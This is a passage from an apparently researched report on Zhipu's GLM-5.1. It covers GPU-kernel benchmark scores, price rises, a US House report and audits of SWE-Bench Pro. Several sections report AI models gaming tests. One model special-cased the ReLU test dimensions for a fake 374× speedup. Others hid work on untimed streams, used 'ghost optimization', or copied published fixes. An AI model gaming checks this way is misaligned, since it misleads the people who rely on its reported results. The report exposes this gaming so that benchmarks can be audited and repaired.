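| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2× | Still improving at the end |

The Decoder's description of Zhipu's four-model chart also identifies GLM-5 and Opus 4.5 as the two models whose curves flattened early, but it gives no turn numbers for either.

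Of Zhipu's three showcase runs, the GPU kernel run is the best evidence that GLM-5.1 keeps improving for longer than GLM-5, because both models had the same budget. Opus 4.6 kept improving for at least as long and finished ahead, so GLM-5.1 isn't unusual among the best models in this respect.

GLM-5 may have stalled because it had no more optimizations to try, or because it declared many of the problems finished before using all its turns. In the second case, a harness that made it continue might have helped. Each curve averages 50 problems, so GLM-5.1's late progress could be slow gains on most of them or large jumps on a few.

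### What the geometric mean hides

The averages are geometric means. For n speedups, the geometric mean is

G = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

If four problems have speedups of 1×, 2×, 2× and 4×, the product of the speedups is 16, and the geometric mean is the fourth root of 16, or 2×. If the last speedup is 64× instead of 4×, the ordinary average rises from 2.25× to 17.25×. The geometric mean rises much less, but that one problem still doubles it from 2× to 4×.

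With 50 problems, each one matters less, and Zhipu capped speedups at 50×, but a few large values can still move the geometric mean a long way. If GLM-5.1 had sped up 45 networks by 2.7× and the other five by 50×, its score would also be 3.6×. If it had reached 50× instead of 3.6× on three problems, it would have matched Claude's 4.2×. No breakdown by problem has turned up, so Claude may have been better on most networks or much better on a handful.

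A geometric mean also needs a rule for failures, because a single zero would make the mean zero. Zhang and colleagues leave out failed problems. Zhipu's figure covers all 50 problems, so either GLM-5.1 produced a working program every time or Zhipu gave failures a nonzero value, perhaps 1×.

The ratio of two geometric means equals the geometric mean of the ratios on the individual problems, so GLM-5.1's programs were on average 3.6 / 1.49, or about 2.4, times as fast as the compiler's at its strongest setting. This figure is more informative than 3.6× for a programmer deciding whether to use an agent at all.

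### Slow baselines

A speedup can come from a slow reference as well as a fast replacement. Recent Nvidia GPUs have Tensor Cores, circuits built for matrix multiplication, and PyTorch can use them for 32-bit numbers in a slightly less precise mode called TF32. Programmers can turn TF32 on with one line of code, but KernelBench's standard reference leaves it off, so a replacement that does little more than turn it on can look like a major improvement.

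Zhang and colleagues turned on TF32 in the reference and added stricter correctness tests. GPT-5.5's average over all three levels fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, so its programs were slower than PyTorch on average. None of the seven models they tested averaged more than 1× at any level.

It is not known whether Zhipu's reference used TF32. The setting probably matters less on Level 3 than elsewhere, because it halved at least one model's speedup on only six of the 50 problems, compared with 37 of 100 on Level 2. GPT-5.5's corrected Level 3 score of 0.92× does not indicate what GLM-5.1's would be, because GPT-5.5 had five separate attempts at each problem and no feedback, while Zhipu's agents could measure and revise their work for 1,200 turns.

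### Loose tests

Two correct programs can give slightly different outputs because GPUs round numbers and may add them in a different order, so evaluators have to allow some error. The original tolerance on Level 3 was 0.01, according to *The FM Agent* (2025), a paper on another optimizing agent. At that tolerance, a program that returns only zeros will pass if all of a network's correct outputs are smaller than 0.01. *The FM Agent* tightened the limit to 0.0001, and Zhipu used the same value.

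A tight tolerance doesn't help when the problem is trivial. Softmax, for example, turns n scores into n shares that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. A program can return 1/n without calculating the softmax and still be exactly right. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that METR removed 43 problems from the three levels for this and similar flaws. The lab later repaired many problems, including Level 3 networks that had carried information over from one test to the next.

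The benchmark's fixed input sizes are another weakness. An agent can write a kernel for exactly one size, which Zhang and colleagues consider a legitimate optimization. But a kernel tuned to one size of image batch may be slower on a larger one, and a company serving a language model has to handle prompts of many lengths. A 3.6× speedup on the benchmark may therefore be smaller in ordinary use.

Knowing the input size also helps a model cheat. One problem requires a kernel for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The test inputs were all positive, so the correct output was the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned the array unchanged if it had the exact dimensions used in the test, and ran a real kernel otherwise. The program scored a 374× speedup but failed when Zhang and colleagues made the inputs negative.

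Other exploits distort the timing. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, and a program that moves its calculations to a stream the timer doesn't measure will seem to finish almost at once. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) also found agents exploiting the repetition in the timing loop. Sometimes a program contains a new kernel but always falls back on the old operation, which *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) calls "ghost optimization".

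### Zhipu's audit

Zhipu had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 audit every solution at very high reasoning effort. According to Lushbinary, they checked that each solution did not exploit the benchmark, worked on arbitrary new inputs, and kept all its calculations on the default stream. Where the audits produced different speedups, Zhipu used the lower one.

These checks cover the ReLU trick and the hidden streams, and using two auditing models makes it less likely that a cheat went undetected. Zhipu ran the audit itself, so it was independent, as VentureBeat calls it, only in the sense that other companies had built the auditing models. One of those models, Opus 4.6, was also among the models being compared.

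AI judges also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 review the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after the stricter tests. The judges agreed on six suspected cheats, but two of those were legitimate. Four confirmed cheats in 453 is a reassuringly low rate for kernels that had already passed tests on new inputs. However, the models that wrote these kernels had no feedback, and an agent with 1,200 turns has many more chances to find a flaw in the test.

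The 50× cap limits how much a cheat that both auditors missed can raise a score. A program with no real speedup that counted as 50× would raise the average over 50 problems by about 8 percent, since 50^(1/50) is 1.08. Claude's lead over GLM-5.1 was about 17 percent, so two undetected cheats could account for nearly all of it, and a few more could have substantially inflated any of the scores. There is no sign that this happened. Comparing each program with the limits of the hardware would have been a stronger check than a cap, because it can also reveal a false speedup of 5×.

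### Automated kernel writing in 2026

Models have become much better at writing GPU kernels since KernelBench appeared in February 2025, when the best model beat eager PyTorch on 12 percent of Level 3 problems with one attempt at each. Part of the improvement comes from spending more on each problem. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) notes that the original experiments cost less than $1 per problem and showed only a small fraction of what models could do at the time.

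By May 2026, GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53 percent of all KernelBench problems under the stricter rules, but its gains came mostly from fusing simple operations. Fusion also helps more with 16-bit numbers, because matrix multiplication is faster and memory traffic takes up a larger share of the total time. With 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, GPT-5.5 averaged a speedup of 1.63× on Level 2 and 1.12× on Level 3.

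Newer benchmarks are stricter about what counts as a success. The company Turing has launched KernelQuest, a set of 100 engineer-written tasks in which an agent must beat a compiled baseline and pass a checker designed to catch cheating. Another benchmark, kernelbench.com, is separate from the Stanford project. According to its developer's funding request on the grant site Manifund, it scores agents against the limits of each GPU and publishes complete records of their work. The developer has disqualified several impressive results after audits. A kernel by Claude Fable 5 survived; it ran its entire computation in a single launch and was 18.7 times as fast as the reference.

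The developer also counts the tokens used for each result, reasoning that a 15× speedup that took 800,000 tokens is a different achievement from one that took 100,000. Zhipu allowed each model up to 60,000 turns across the 50 problems, but no token count or cost for GLM-5.1's 3.6× speedup has turned up.

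## Price rises and demand for Chinese coding subscriptions

Zhipu charges API customers per token and GLM Coding Plan subscribers a fixed fee for use up to a limit. Both became more expensive in 2026, and one of the increases came with the open release of GLM-5.1. Reported figures for that increase range from 8 percent to a doubling, mostly because they are based on different starting prices.

### Subscription prices

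The GLM Coding Plan was very cheap at first. Its lowest tier, Lite, had a first-purchase price of $3 a month in late 2025, according to *The GLM Coding Plan Went Viral in North America*, a blog post by the software company remio. Soon after its January stock market listing, Zhipu could not keep up with requests to GLM-4.7, then its main model, and temporarily limited new sign-ups to 20 percent of the usual capacity.

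On February 12, Zhipu raised subscription prices by at least 30 percent with immediate effect but exempted existing subscribers, according to Li and Cash's Reuters report, *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* (2026). Zhipu also ended the first-purchase discount but kept the discounts for paying by the quarter or year. Customers outside China faced an increase of 30 to 60 percent, according to TrendForce's *Rising Costs and Demand Drive China’s LLM Price Jump* (2026), which cites a Chinese news site. Losing the discount raised the price for new customers more than the official increase did, with the Lite plan going from $3 to about $10.

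The second rise, on April 11, applied only outside China. The table shows approximate monthly prices. The September prices come from MindStudio's *GLM Coding Plan Pricing* and, for China, from Ma (2026), *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions*.

| Where and when | Lite | Pro | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas, late 2025, first purchase | $3 | | |
| Overseas, February, paid quarterly | $10 | | |
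| Overseas, from April 11 | $18 | $72 | $160 |
| Overseas, around September | $18 | $80 | $168 |
| China, April | $7 | $21 | $68 |
| China, September | | $80 | |

The new $18 price is 80 percent higher than the earlier $10, so the claim that subscriptions "doubled" in April, which compares those two prices, overstates the increase. For someone who paid quarterly both times, the increase was closer to 60 percent, because Zhipu charged $48.60 a quarter for Lite after the change, or $16.20 a month. The $18 price is six times the $3 offer.

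remio needs some caution as a source, since it also repeats the unsupported claim that Zhipu trained GLM-5.1 on 100,000 Huawei chips. But its April prices fit Zhipu's quarterly ones, which are exactly 10 percent below three months at $18 and $160.

Zhipu did not keep its promise to existing subscribers for long. On April 30 it switched off automatic renewal for the oldest plans, which had no weekly usage limit. It gave those subscribers two free months on the equivalent current plan and a temporary 50 percent discount, but they would eventually have to accept the higher price and a weekly limit.

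Zhipu also restricted the number of new subscriptions at times. It lifted the restrictions on July 31 after expanding its data centers, according to *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅* (吕, 2026), published by the business news outlet Yicai. A day earlier, Zhipu had replaced the old plans with a credit system in which every token counts against both a five-hour and a weekly allowance. Usage consumes twice as many credits on weekdays from 2 to 6 p.m. Singapore time, which is the middle of the night in New York and morning in much of Europe.

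The biggest increase of the year was in China, where the Pro tier went from 149 to 538 yuan a month. Ma attributes this to the credit system and the move from GLM-5 to GLM-5.3. The Chinese price for Pro was less than a third of the overseas price in April and almost exactly the same by September.

Under Zhipu's latest terms, the cheapest overseas plan still costs $18, but requests for GLM-5.1 now go automatically to GLM-5.3.

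### The April API increase

Zhipu's official price list, *Pricing*, confirms that GLM-5.1 costs $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. There is also a lower price for cached input, meaning text that Zhipu's servers have recently processed for the same customer. The list is enough to reconcile the different figures for April:

| Price per million tokens | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5 | GLM-5-Turbo | GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 vs. GLM-5 | GLM-5.1 vs. Turbo |
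|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.60 | $1.00 | $1.20 | $1.40 | +40% | +17% |
| Cached input | $0.11 | $0.20 | $0.24 | $0.26 | +30% | +8% |
| Output | $2.20 | $3.20 | $4.00 | $4.40 | +38% | +10% |

Wallstreetcn's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS Raises Prices by Another 10% and Releases GLM-5.1, Stock Surges!* (2026) gives a price increase of 8 to 17 percent over GLM-5-Turbo. The 10 percent that CnTechPost took from OpenRouter matches the increase in the output price over GLM-5-Turbo. Compared with GLM-5, the increase is about 40 percent.

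Some price trackers list GLM-5.1 at $1.26 and $3.96. LLM Gateway's page *GLM-5.1* shows that these are a reseller's prices after a 10 percent discount.

GLM-5 stayed on the list at $1.00 for input and $3.20 for output, and GLM-4.7 at $0.60 and $2.20. The API "increase" was therefore the higher price of a new model, and customers could avoid it by staying with an older one. This was also true of much of the February increase, which TrendForce puts at 67 to 100 percent for overseas API customers. Going from GLM-4.7 to GLM-5 raised the price of new input by 67 percent, but the price of output by only 45 percent.

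Wallstreetcn called the April price increase at least the second of the year. According to Dolphin Research, it was the third for the API, because Zhipu had already raised prices with GLM-5 and again after GLM-5-Turbo, by a total of 83 percent within one quarter. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* shows that Zhipu kept GLM-5.1's prices for GLM-5.2 in June.

### The cost of a long session

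The price of cached input determines most of an agent's bill. A model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness must resend the session's history each time. Almost all of that text is unchanged from the previous request, so the server can reuse the attention data it has already computed. Zhipu charges less than a fifth of the normal input price for these tokens.

Suppose an agent makes 1,200 requests, about the number of steps in Zhipu's desktop run. Each request contains an average of 80,000 tokens, 78,000 cached and 2,000 new, and the model writes 1,000 tokens in reply. The session then uses 93.6 million tokens of cached input, 2.4 million of new input and 1.2 million of output.

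Hugging Face gives Claude Opus 4.6's prices as $5 for input and $25 for output. By Anthropic's usual rules, reading cached input costs a tenth of the input price, and storing new input in the cache costs 25 percent more than the input price. The same session would cost:

| | GLM-5 | GLM-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $18.72 | $24.34 | $46.80 |
| New input | $2.40 | $3.36 | $15.00 |
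| Output | $3.84 | $5.28 | $30.00 |
| Total | $24.96 | $32.98 | $91.80 |
| Total if nothing is cached | $99.84 | $139.68 | $510.00 |

Cached input makes up 74 percent of GLM-5.1's bill. A 10 percent cut in the cached-input price would save $2.43, compared with 53 cents for the same cut in the output price.

Claude's output costs 5.7 times as much as GLM-5.1's, but the whole session costs only 2.8 times as much, because the gap in cached prices is much smaller ($0.50 against $0.26). Anyone who compares only input and output prices will overestimate the savings from GLM-5.1 on long tasks. The ratio also depends on how many requests each model needs. If GLM-5.1 needed three times as many requests as Claude, each of the same size, it would cost more.

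The bill also depends on how well the cache works. If a tenth of the cached tokens had to be processed again as new input, GLM-5.1's bill for this session would rise by $10.67, or 32 percent, which is the same percentage by which it exceeds GLM-5's. A poorly designed harness that keeps changing the start of the history can therefore add as much to a customer's bill as the price increase.

CnTechPost reported that GLM-5.1's price for cached tokens was now close to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-priced model, and called this a first for a Chinese model. Sonnet's cached price is $0.30, so the comparison is correct. Wallstreetcn omitted the word "cached", which makes the models sound similarly expensive overall, but Sonnet's output costs $15, more than three times as much as GLM-5.1's.

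### Why Zhipu raised prices on a model it gives away

Anyone can download GLM-5.1 under the MIT license, but few customers have the hardware to run it. Zhipu sells computing time, and in early 2026 it did not have enough. Zhipu said in its February notice that users and requests were growing quickly and it was spending more on computing power to keep the service stable under heavy load.

Agents are a large part of the reason for this demand. Zhipu estimated that one instruction from a Coding Plan subscriber leads to 15 to 20 requests to the model. Paid token use rose fifteenfold within six months of the plan's launch, according to Dolphin Research's notes on Zhipu's March earnings call. Zhipu's other subscription, the Claw Plan, gained 400,000 users in its first 20 days.

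A fixed fee makes heavy use expensive for Zhipu. Before the credit system, it estimated that a month's allowance was worth 15 to 30 times the subscription fee at API prices. For the $18 tier that is $270 to $540, enough for 8 to 16 of the GLM-5.1 sessions described above. Many subscribers presumably use much less than their allowance, but an agent that works overnight can use all of it. Raising the fee, adding weekly limits and charging more at busy times all reduce this risk.

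Zhipu also needed the money. It lost 4.72 billion yuan in 2025, about 6.5 times its revenue of 724 million. Mo and Chen reported for Reuters that cloud services brought in only 190.4 million yuan of that revenue, though this was almost four times the previous year's figure. They also reported that demand for the API rose by 400 percent in the first quarter while its price rose by 83 percent. Zhipu therefore had little reason to keep prices down.

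Zhipu reported in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* that its average API price rose about 101 percent from the start of the year to late August. Use of the Coding Plan grew more than 23-fold over the same period. Revenue for the half-year was 954 million yuan, five times as much as a year earlier, and the loss shrank by 12 percent to 2.07 billion yuan.

Higher prices alone won't make the company profitable soon. Research and development cost 2.13 billion yuan in those six months, more than twice the revenue. If the API business had charged 10 percent more without losing any customers, it would have brought in another 83 million yuan, equal to 4 percent of the loss.

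The profit margins are also lower than one would expect from Zhipu's other figures. Zhipu said the cost of processing a token had fallen by 80 percent since January. If prices had doubled and costs had fallen that much for all of its sales, the gross margin of the API business would have risen from 18.9 percent to more than 90 percent, but it rose only to 24.6 percent. Timing explains part of the gap, because the margin is an average for January to June and the cost savings may have come late. Cheap subscriptions probably explain some of the rest, since a subscriber's tokens bring in far less than the API price.

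Zhipu has since added capacity. It said in its interim results that it ran its models on more than 100,000 Chinese chips, and TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reported in August that the company had added over 50,000. The extra capacity let Zhipu accept new subscribers again but didn't lower subscription prices.

### The share price

Zhipu's shares rose after the price increase, by nearly 19 percent at one point on April 8, according to Wallstreetcn. Investing.com's *Zhipu shares jump on second AI price hike this year* gives a gain of 16.2 percent to HK$904.50, almost eight times the January listing price. GLM-5.1 and its higher price arrived together, so it's unclear which of them investors were responding to. The shares had also risen by as much as 35 percent in March, when Zhipu reported a larger loss for 2025. Wallstreetcn attributed that rise to investors caring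 more about future sales than about the loss.

The stock was extremely volatile after that. It reached a record HK$1,993 on May 28, valuing Zhipu at more than HK$880 billion, or $112 billion, according to Caixin Global (2026). On June 15 it rose by up to 48 percent to HK$1,620 after the launch of GLM-5.2, according to Chang's *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*. This implies that the stock had closed at about HK$1,095 the trading day before, 45 percent below the record. It stood at HK$1,230 on September 1, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026).

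### Subscribers outside China

The 242,000 developers who paid for the Coding Plan in March lived in 196 countries, according to Dolphin Research's notes. They made up about 6 percent of the more than four million businesses and developers that Zhipu said its platform had served. Zhipu's count does not show how many subscribers were outside China or how many were in the United States.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on a visit to a Shanghai AI conference, describes foreign demand as the main source of growth for Chinese AI companies, because Chinese users pay little for text models. That may be one reason Zhipu raised overseas prices first.

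remio describes the typical North American subscriber as an independent developer or a member of a small team. The price was the main attraction: $3 a month for Lite, when Anthropic's Claude Pro cost $20. A subscription also worked in more than 20 coding tools, including Claude Code and Cline, so developers could keep the harness they already knew and pay Zhipu for the model.

Limits on American plans probably also helped, though there is less evidence for this. Zhipu advertised higher usage limits than standard plans, and MindStudio compares Zhipu's $18 tier with the $100 or $200 a month that OpenAI and Anthropic charge heavy users. Chang wrote that Zhipu and other Chinese companies hoped to attract customers who were leaving American models because of high prices and geopolitical bans.

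The April increase removed much of the price advantage for people who needed only a basic plan, since Lite now cost $2 less than Claude Pro. Lite remained much cheaper than the American companies' top tiers, but that comparison is of little use without information on how much work each plan allows.

Subscribers had several complaints:

- **Unequal prices:** From April, a foreign customer paid $160 for the same Max plan that cost about $68 in China. Chinese developers called the difference a "passport tax", and some foreigners with access to Chinese payment services bought the domestic plan instead.
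- **Smaller allowances:** Some users said that they could do less per session after the upgrade to GLM-5.1. Later terms made the tradeoff explicit for GLM-5.3, which used up the older plans' allowance three times as fast at peak hours.
- **Degraded output:** Users complained about the garbled text that Zhipu later traced in part to its busy servers.

remio's account of the smaller allowances includes no measurements, so it is unclear how many people they affected. The server faults are better documented, and they fit the rest of the story, in which the company sold more use than its computers could comfortably handle.

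Subscriptions are only one way Chinese models reach American users. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese models accounted for 57 percent of the tokens US companies used through OpenRouter in one week of July. This doesn't mean they had most of the American market. OpenRouter makes it easy to compare prices and switch, so it attracts customers looking for cheap models, while many large companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider.

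### The House report

Two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating this trend in April 2026, the month GLM-5.1 came out. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results on November 20. The announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

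The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as capable as the best American systems. It added that no American open-weight model offers the same performance at the same price. The committees also accused major Chinese developers of using fake accounts to collect the output of American models and copy their abilities.

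The US lawmakers' investigation focused on three companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the most detail on the first two. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one could take six months.

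Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Both used downloaded weights, so even if they had chosen GLM-5.1, Zhipu's price increases would not have affected them and their use would not have added to Zhipu's revenue. The committees acknowledged that running the models in the United States also greatly reduces the risk of sending customer data to China. Coding Plan subscribers, by contrast, send their code to Zhipu's service.

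The committees argued that Chinese companies had entered a "monetization phase", in which models that are "cheap to adopt can become costly to depend on". They cited new licenses that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Zhipu's subscription pricing fits this description. Its cheapest overseas plan rose from $3 to $18 in a few months while the company was losing money.

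The argument for dependence is weaker. A programmer can leave the Coding Plan by changing a few settings in Claude Code, and a company that has already downloaded GLM-5.1 can keep using it on the original terms. DoorDash's six months show that switching can be slow once a company has built a model into a larger system, but replacing an American model could take just as long, because the company would still have to adapt and test the new one.

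The committees discussed Zhipu mainly as a security concern. They noted that it is on the Entity List, warned about the hacking abilities of its newest open model, and devoted part of an annex to the company and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force.

The report ends with 12 recommendations, several of which Smalley (2026) lists in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, an article for the cybersecurity news site The Record. The committees want the government to support American open-weight models, require companies to document which models their products contain, and bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Those bans would not stop an ordinary programmer from subscribing to the Coding Plan.

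None of the three companies immediately answered The Record's request for comment. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supported the report. He said companies would always ignore security to save money upfront, and that China was using state policy and capital to kill competition.

Chinese industry experts had criticized the investigation months earlier, when the committees asked DoorDash for documents. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who called the request politically driven and said such actions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The committees' own findings support the point about costs. In Fortune, DoorDash's technology chief, Andy Fang, says the company gives "lower-level work" to Kimi, a model from Zhipu's Chinese rival Moonshot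 AI, and gets better quality for less money.

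## May to October 2026: audits of SWE-Bench Pro

GLM-5.1's score of 58.4 percent on SWE-Bench Pro is only as reliable as the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Several groups audited those tasks in 2026, and the two most thorough audits both suggest that nearly 30 percent have faulty instructions or tests. Scale AI, which built the benchmark, eventually repaired or removed 480 tasks, some for less serious problems.

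An independent auditor gave the first warning on February 24, 2026, the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor had checked 100 random tasks with help from Claude, and urged developers not to switch to SWE-Bench Pro.

The auditor complained most often that the tests barely checked the requested function, or that the written requirements went far beyond what the tests needed. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, was to let people register with an invitation but no email address, yet both tests supplied one. Another came from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The project's original code had a bug that made the "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of". The project later fixed the bug, but the benchmark kept the earlier tests, so an agent that wrote the operator correctly would fail.

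### Datacurve's audit in May

Datacurve audited SWE-Bench Pro in May while introducing its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt every task three times. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem, and Datacurve compared its judgments with the results of the benchmarks' own tests. By this measure, SWE-Bench Pro's tests had a wrong-rejection rate of 24 percent and a wrong-acceptance rate of 8.5 percent. For DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1 and 0.3 percent.

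Morph added the two SWE-Bench Pro figures, 24 percent and 8.5 percent, and concluded that the tests had misgraded about a third of all attempts. Adding them is valid only if both are shares of all attempts. VentureBeat's wording suggests that 24 percent is a share of the correct patches and 8.5 percent a share of the wrong ones. If so, the overall error rate can't be higher than 24 percent.

Datacurve was comparing its own product with a rival, and it relied on an AI judge that can itself be wrong. Datacurve says on its website that SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are single-file changes, although the average reference solution touches 4.1 files. The 900 attempts on each benchmark covered only 30 tasks, so a handful of badly broken tasks could account for most of the wrong rejections. If each fault affects a whole task, the 24 percent figure has a standard error of about eight points.

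### OpenAI's audit in July

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes an audit of all 731 tasks in the public set. An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways.

In one review, AI agents worked inside each task's repository, where they could run the tests and check whether the surrounding code settled an apparent ambiguity. They went through each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. The result was 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken.

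The engineers and the agents' review disagreed most about tests that check too little. This fault was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' review assigned it to 4.1 percent. Where the agents' review had assigned a fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with it in 74 percent of cases.

The estimate could be too low or too high. The 445 tasks that passed the filter were not reviewed further, so OpenAI may have missed some faults. The engineers could read the automated analysis after forming a first opinion, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. OpenAI also had a reason to dislike the benchmark, because GPT-5.5's reported score of 58.6 percent was far below Claude Mythos Preview's 77.8. But Scale had the opposite interest, and its later review produced a similar number.

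Models can pass broken tasks. OpenAI noted that the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved all the others. It may have guessed what the tests required, reproduced the original fix from its training data or passed because a test was weak.

OpenAI withdrew its February recommendation. It asked for new benchmarks with tasks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, instead of tasks taken from a project's history.

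### Four kinds of fault

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories. The first is overly strict tests, which require some detail of the original programmer's solution that the prompt doesn't mention. The "get_annotation" task in SWE-bench Verified had this fault, because its tests required a function name that the prompt didn't give.

An underspecified prompt omits something the program has to do. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Scale's paper on its repairs, gives an example from vuls, a security scanner. The agent has to make the scanner list the applications on a Mac, including one whose proper name can't be read. The instructions didn't say to drop ".app" from the folder's name in that case, so some agents reported "Sample.app" where the hidden test expected "Sample".

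A prompt is misleading when it specifies something different from what the tests check. OpenAI found a task about formatting a table of contents in which the prompt specified the exact spacing and gave examples with one space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests required two. An agent that followed the instructions exactly therefore failed.

All three of these faults cause correct work to fail, while low-coverage tests let incomplete work pass. One flipt task requires a cache, which stores data so that a program can fetch it again quickly. Its tests check only error handling, so a cache that never stores or returns anything can pass.

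These problems have a common cause. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tests that come with a fix were written to confirm one particular patch, not to grade every possible solution. The original programmers could also settle unclear points in conversation, which an agent can't do.

### Copied fixes and SWE-Bench Pro Verified

Some tasks were faulty, and some agents also obtained the published fix for a task or passed the tests without solving it.

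Morph reports that Datacurve flagged Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 for using published fixes on more than 12 percent of the tasks it reviewed, but did not flag GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. A separate report in March put the rate for Opus 4.6 at 21 percent across 100 tasks.

A model that copies a fix may still be able to solve the task without it. During Scale's repairs, one frontier model copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. When Scale blocked access to those solutions, the model still solved 237 of the 351 tasks, about two-thirds. The other 114 would account for almost 16 percentage points on the 731-task set.

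Pujun Zheng and colleagues addressed both problems in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, which appeared in September. They blocked access to published fixes, revised 102 tasks that public reports and earlier audits, including OpenAI's, had identified as faulty, and checked the revisions with trial runs by AI models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that after the leaks were closed, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. A net loss of 171 tasks would lower a score on the full set by more than 23 points.

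That loss is far larger than the 4.6 points between first and last place in Zhipu's April table, but it comes from one model, and others may have copied much less. CAIS had closed the known leaks in its tests and still measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 56.7 percent, close to the 57.3 in Zhipu's table. Copying therefore probably doesn't explain Claude's place in that table. No comparable check exists for GLM-5.1, and it is unclear whether Zhipu blocked access to published fixes in its runs.

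### Scale's repairs: SWE-Bench Pro V2

Scale released a repaired version of the public set on September 22, according to Morph, and the paper followed in October. The paper's two lead authors work at Scale and at Reflection AI, which develops its own models.

An automated audit first flagged 387 tasks for engineers to revise. Two further audits by AI systems then flagged 200, which matches OpenAI's count by coincidence. In one, an agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution without running anything, and flagged 161 tasks. In the other, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 attempted every task, and an AI judge decided whether the model or the task caused each failure. This added 39 tasks, mostly ones whose problems became visible only when the tests rejected a capable agent's reasonable solution.

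Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the AI auditors' flags, each working in a programming language they used professionally. The flag they rejected most often was the claim that the instructions gave away the solution. Of the 200 flagged tasks, Scale changed 68, discarded 89 and left 43 as they were.

If the instructions left out something that the hidden tests checked, the engineers added it without explaining how to program it. They never changed a test to match the instructions, and they normally discarded the task if the tests were at fault. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a working solution from the revised instructions alone. This is a stronger check than a trial run by a model, which might reproduce the original fix from its training data.

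A final review of the whole set led to changes in another 340 tasks. The table gives Scale's count for all stages, with each task listed under its main fault:

| Fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or test environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
| Tests too weak or checking incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
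| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The total of 480 is almost two-thirds of the benchmark, but that doesn't mean two-thirds of the tasks were broken. For 223 of the 480, Scale changed only the files that control the grading. Many of those tasks had run a project's entire test suite when only a few tests mattered, which could use up the available time or memory. Scale also counted 15 tasks whose instructions it had only reworded or expanded.

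Without the first row and the "other" row, 212 tasks remain, or 29 percent of the original set. Leaving out instructions that give away the solution, which OpenAI's categories do not include, lowers the share to 26 percent. Both figures are close to OpenAI's estimate, even though Scale used different auditors and had an incentive to find fewer faults in its own benchmark.

Scale also tightened the graders for all tasks and blocked the agents' access to published fixes. The reference solutions pass all 642 remaining tasks, and an empty patch fails them all.

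### Scores after the repairs

Eleven systems solved between 87.2 and 99.4 percent of the repaired tasks. The table's second column shows the scores that the models' developers reported for the original 731 tasks, as listed by Morph. Blank cells mean Morph has no score.

| Model | Original set | V2, 642 tasks | Hard set, 51 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | | 99.1 | 92.2 |
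| Kimi K3 | | 97.5 | 88.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 96.9 | 90.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | | 95.6 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6 | 95.5 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | | 94.9 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.2 | 93.2 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 63.4 | 92.4 | 86.3 |
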